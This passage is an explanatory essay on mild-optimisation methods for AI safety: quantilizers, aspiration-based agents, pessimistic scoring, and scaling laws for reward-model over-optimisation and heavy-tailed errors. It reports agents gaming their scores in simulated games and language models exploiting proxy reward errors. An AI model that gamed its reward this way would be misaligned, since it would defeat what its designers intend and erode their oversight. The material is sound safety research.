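The same bound applies to the probability of harm. If ordinary actions cause harm one time in a million and *q* is 1%, the quantilizer causes harm at most one time in ten thousand. The proof assumes nothing about the estimates, so the bound holds however wrong they are, and it covers harms that nobody has thought of.

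*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains that no other rule with the same guarantee as a quantilizer has a higher estimated value. If a rule made some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as in the base distribution, and all the hidden harm lay in that action, the rule would break the guarantee. The best an agent can do is to multiply the base probabilities of the highest-ranked actions by 1/*q* until they add up to 1, as a quantilizer does.

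### Where the guarantee weakens

The bound is the base distribution's risk divided by *q*. If ordinary actions cause a flood one time in a thousand, a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1% has a bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing. The base risk is also usually uncertain. If the operator's only evidence is a thousand seasons without a flood, the upper limit of 0.3% on the base risk becomes 30% for a quantilizer with a *q* of 1%.

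The proof also requires costs that are never negative. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden cost of 100 and the rest have a hidden benefit of 100. The average hidden cost is zero, but a quantilizer that happens to select only from the costly half has a cost of 100. Carey shows that if hidden benefits and losses can both be unlimited, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee. Using the probability of harm as the cost avoids this problem because a probability can't be negative.

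Applying the rule at every step instead of once makes the bound much weaker. Suppose a flood requires three mistakes in a row, each with a base probability of 1%, so the base risk is one in a million. A quantilizer with a *q* of 10% can raise the probability of each mistake to 10%, which makes the total risk one in a thousand. That is 1,000 times the base risk, compared with at most 10 times if the rule is applied once. Over *n* steps the factor can reach (1/*q*)ⁿ.

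The factor stays at 1/*q* if the steps are independent and the total harm is the sum of the harm from each step. It also does if the agent applies the rule once, to complete plans, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps, so ranking them all soon becomes impractical.

### Quantilizers in three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent's score did not match what the designer wanted:

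- A car in a valley should reach a finish line quickly, but the score rewards it for being far to the right. The maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish.
- A one-legged robot should hop forwards, but the score rewards leaning forwards. The maximiser leaned and fell over.
- A pinball player should score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers. The maximiser trapped it there.

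The base distributions came from human players, who supplied between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations per task. The quantilizers learned to imitate the demonstrations with the highest scores. They did better than the maximiser in all three tasks. They did better than plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and that improvement was substantial only when *q* was 1%.

Pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee, yet the quantilizers did somewhat worse there than an agent that imitated every demonstration. The guarantee limits hidden harm but does not ensure good results. Carey also points out that the agents had only samples from the base distribution and imitated them imperfectly. An agent imitating the top 1% of the 380 pinball games would have fewer than four games to learn from.

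A commenter on Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Building one by sampling is easier, if a safe model to sample from already exists. One can draw 1,000 answers from a language model and pick at random from the ten with the highest scores. The chosen answer is still at most 100 times as likely to be harmful as a single draw from the model, because the ten can't include more harmful answers than the thousand.

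### Aiming for a set value

MIRI discusses the objection that a satisficer, which accepts any action that is good enough, might build a maximiser. A quantilizer is unlikely to build one if people rarely do.

SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that do not maximise, gives the agent a target, called an aspiration, and requires its expected total to equal that target. A satisficer's expected total only has to be at least the target. If the target is 10, a satisficer could choose an action with an expected total of 1,000, but that action would miss the aspiration.

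None of the reservoir's four options has an expected value of exactly 10, but the operator can reach 10 by choosing between two of them at random. Filling with probability 1/6 and otherwise raising the level slightly gives 20/6 + 8 × 5/6 = 10. Filling with probability 11/13 and otherwise relying on the barrier also gives 10, but is far more dangerous. In the SatisfIA researchers' extreme example, an agent restores the Earth's average temperature, in expectation, by choosing at random between an ice age and runaway warming. They therefore want agents to use separate safety criteria, such as avoiding extreme actions, to choose among the ways of meeting a target.

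For a task with several steps, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals that each action still allows. Suppose it wants 2.5 apples on average. A bus reaches the market two times out of three, and there the agent can buy three apples or six.

1. Taking the bus allows an expected total anywhere from 2 to 4 apples. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way up this range.
2. If the agent reaches the market, the range becomes 3 to 6. A quarter of the way up is 3.75, which becomes the new target.
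3. The agent buys six apples with probability 1/4 and three otherwise, an average of 3.75.
4. Overall, it brings home 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5 apples on average.

The method provably meets any achievable target if the world model is correct. But if the bus really arrives only one time in three, the agent averages 1.25 apples and misses its target. If the task repeats every week, the household can raise the next target to make up the shortfall, but an operator can't make up for a flooded valley this way.

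A modest target can reduce the damage from a wrong model, but how much it helps depends on which actions the agent uses to reach it. If filling actually has a 5% chance of causing a flood, a maximiser gets −10, while an operator who aims for 10 by mixing filling with the slight rise gets 5. An operator who aims for 10 by mixing filling with the barrier gets about −15, which is worse than the maximiser.

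### Subtracting a margin for uncertainty

A pessimistic score is an estimate minus a multiple *k* of its standard error. With the standard errors from the earlier shrinkage example, filling scores 20 − 10*k* and the slight rise scores 8 − *k*, so the operator prefers the slight rise when *k* is above about 1.3. If every estimate had the same standard error, the subtraction would not change the ranking.

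Pessimism protects against options whose estimates are very uncertain. Suppose every option's true value lies within some margin of its estimate, and each option's score is its estimate minus that margin. Let *c* be the option with the highest score and *b* the option with the highest true value.

1. The true value of *c* is at least its score.
2. The score of *c* is at least the score of *b*.
3. The estimate for *b* is at most one margin below its true value, and the score subtracts the margin again, so the score of *b* is at most two of its margins below its true value.
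4. The operator therefore loses at most twice the margin of the best option.

A maximiser can lose the margin of the best option plus the margin of the option it chose. The chosen option's margin may be enormous, because unreliable estimates often rank highest. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a related result by Zhu and colleagues for AI systems that learn from human preferences. Training on the plain estimate can fail where training on a pessimistic one succeeds, as long as the data cover the relevant options.

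Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's pessimistic agent extends this caution to whole world models. It chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward over a set of plausible models. On its own, it would explore too little to learn much, so it sometimes defers to a mentor, who may be a person. Cohen and Hutter prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and defers less and less often. Like a quantilizer, it needs a safe source of behaviour to start from.

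### Over-optimising a proxy

AI developers often train a language model to give answers that score highly on a reward model, a proxy that predicts what people would prefer. Training can exploit the proxy's errors. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxies on its judgements, optimised answers against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

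They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, which is the average of ln(new probability/original probability) over the new model's answers. According to Aouad and colleagues, the gold score first rose with the square root of the divergence, so quadrupling the divergence doubled the gain. Beyond some point, it levelled off or fell.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger proxies gave higher gold scores, while the size of the optimised model made little difference between the two sizes tested. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the proxy on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

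Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues propose one, based on a model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2*p*M)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. K limits how selective the model can be, and M limits how much information the training data provides about which answers are better. If *p* is 0.1%, then 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.6σ, and increasing the divergence beyond about 6.4 can't raise that limit. A thousand times as many comparisons would raise it only to about 5.2σ.

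In their experiments, a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters judged pairs of answers, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on up to 300,000 of these judgements. For each number of judgements, M, the researchers drew up to 8,192 answers per question, selected the one with the highest proxy score, and recorded the highest average gold score across the numbers of draws they tried. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while M itself explained 57.1%. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, which is too close to 99.2% to show which of the two logarithmic rules is right at that size.

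The theorem explains why the gain levels off but not why it would fall. To show that the limit is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy equal to the average true reward given the data. Optimising that proxy harder never reduces the expected true reward. Using this average is again the Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse, but real proxies do not equal it.

The researchers also used the gold model to locate each peak, but a developer doesn't have that model. With only the proxy, the developer sees a score that keeps rising and has to decide where to stop optimising.

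A more general result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) has the same difficulty. The paper gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed goal defined only by outcomes causes a catastrophe, unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe. For example, an AI system that made random changes to the software of an electricity grid would rarely get one accepted. Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. But someone has to find the right amount, and random behaviour is not safe everywhere.

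### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers commonly limit or penalise KL divergence during training to keep a model close to the original. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail completely when the errors in the proxy have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size increases.

Suppose the probability that an answer's error exceeds *x* is 1/*x*³. A new policy can make answers with errors above some threshold more common and otherwise behave like the original:

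| Threshold | Original probability | New probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

Either change raises the average proxy score by more than 10. Higher thresholds do so with even less divergence, so any divergence limit above zero still allows some of these policies. If true value has light tails, a policy this close to the original can hardly improve it, so the extra score is almost entirely error. If the errors were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 would require a divergence of 50.

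Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but they don't prove that training will find them. They also prove that weakening the penalty on divergence raises true value without limit if errors and true values are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true value has no upper limit. The fall in Gao and colleagues' gold scores therefore needs another explanation, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on true value. For example, if only mediocre answers have noisy scores, the very highest scores will come almost entirely from mediocre answers.

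Selecting actions with scores above a threshold, as satisficers and quantilizers do, also fails when errors have heavy tails. Suppose true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores are exact, except that one action in a thousand, regardless of its true value, mistakenly gets a huge bonus that varies in size.

| Share *q* | Chosen actions with a mistaken bonus | Average true value |
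|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.74 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.43 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1.68 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

A quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1% is no better than imitation. If the actions with mistaken bonuses are also the harmful ones, the harm in each row equals the quantilizer's bound, so in the last row every action the quantilizer takes is harmful.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models would score very highly. If a policy used the best sequence from this search 1% of the time, its average score would rise by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

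Putting an upper and lower limit on the score prevents this failure, but, as with any bounded utility, the agent then gives little or no weight to differences between extreme outcomes. This is a serious drawback for an agent that trades shares, which ought to care about the size of huge losses.

### When the estimate is a probability of harm

The probability of harm is a bounded score, so a few enormous errors can't dominate the average when someone minimises it. But a limit on KL divergence still does little to prevent rare harms. If the original policy causes harm one time in a million, a divergence of 0.08 is enough to raise that to 1%. A quantilizer with a *q* of 1% can have a divergence of 4.6 and causes harm at most one time in ten thousand, but another policy with the same divergence could cause harm 38% of the time. This is because KL divergence averages the logarithms of the changes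 in probability, whereas a quantilizer limits how much the probability of any action can increase.

A harm minimiser could use a quantilizer by choosing at random from the share *q* of ordinary actions with the lowest estimated risks. The bound still holds, but imitating the base distribution would already guarantee the base risk, so a small *q* may add more risk than it removes. Suppose ordinary actions have a 1% flood risk overall. One in a thousand is certain to cause a flood, but the world model omits the cause, so the estimated risk of these actions is zero. An operator who takes the action with the lowest estimate may well choose one of them. Choosing from the lowest tenth gives a risk of at least 1%, which is no improvement. Choosing from the lowest half limits the risk from these actions to 0.2% and still avoids the actions with the highest estimated risks.

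An aspiration can set the probability of harm directly, because this probability equals the expected total when a harmful outcome counts as 1 and any other outcome as 0. An operator who aimed for a flood risk of exactly 0.15% would have to reject safer plans, so it makes more sense to aim for anything between zero and 0.15%, which is a risk cap. Aspirations are more useful for limiting the benefit the operator pursues. For example, the operator can reach an expected value of 5 by holding the level with probability 1/3 and otherwise raising it slightly. The estimated flood risk is then 0.17%, compared with 2% for filling.

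Pessimistic scoring carries over most directly. The operator adds the margin instead of subtracting it and picks the option with the lowest upper limit on risk. By the earlier argument, the chosen option's true risk exceeds the lowest available by at most twice the safest option's margin. In the discussion of risk caps, the upper limits were 0.26% for holding the level and 2.2% for the barrier, so the operator holds the level. The barrier's margin is wide because the engineers doubted that its two gates fail independently. If they had trusted its estimate as much as the one for holding the level, its upper limit would have been about 0.13%, and the operator would have relied on the barrier.
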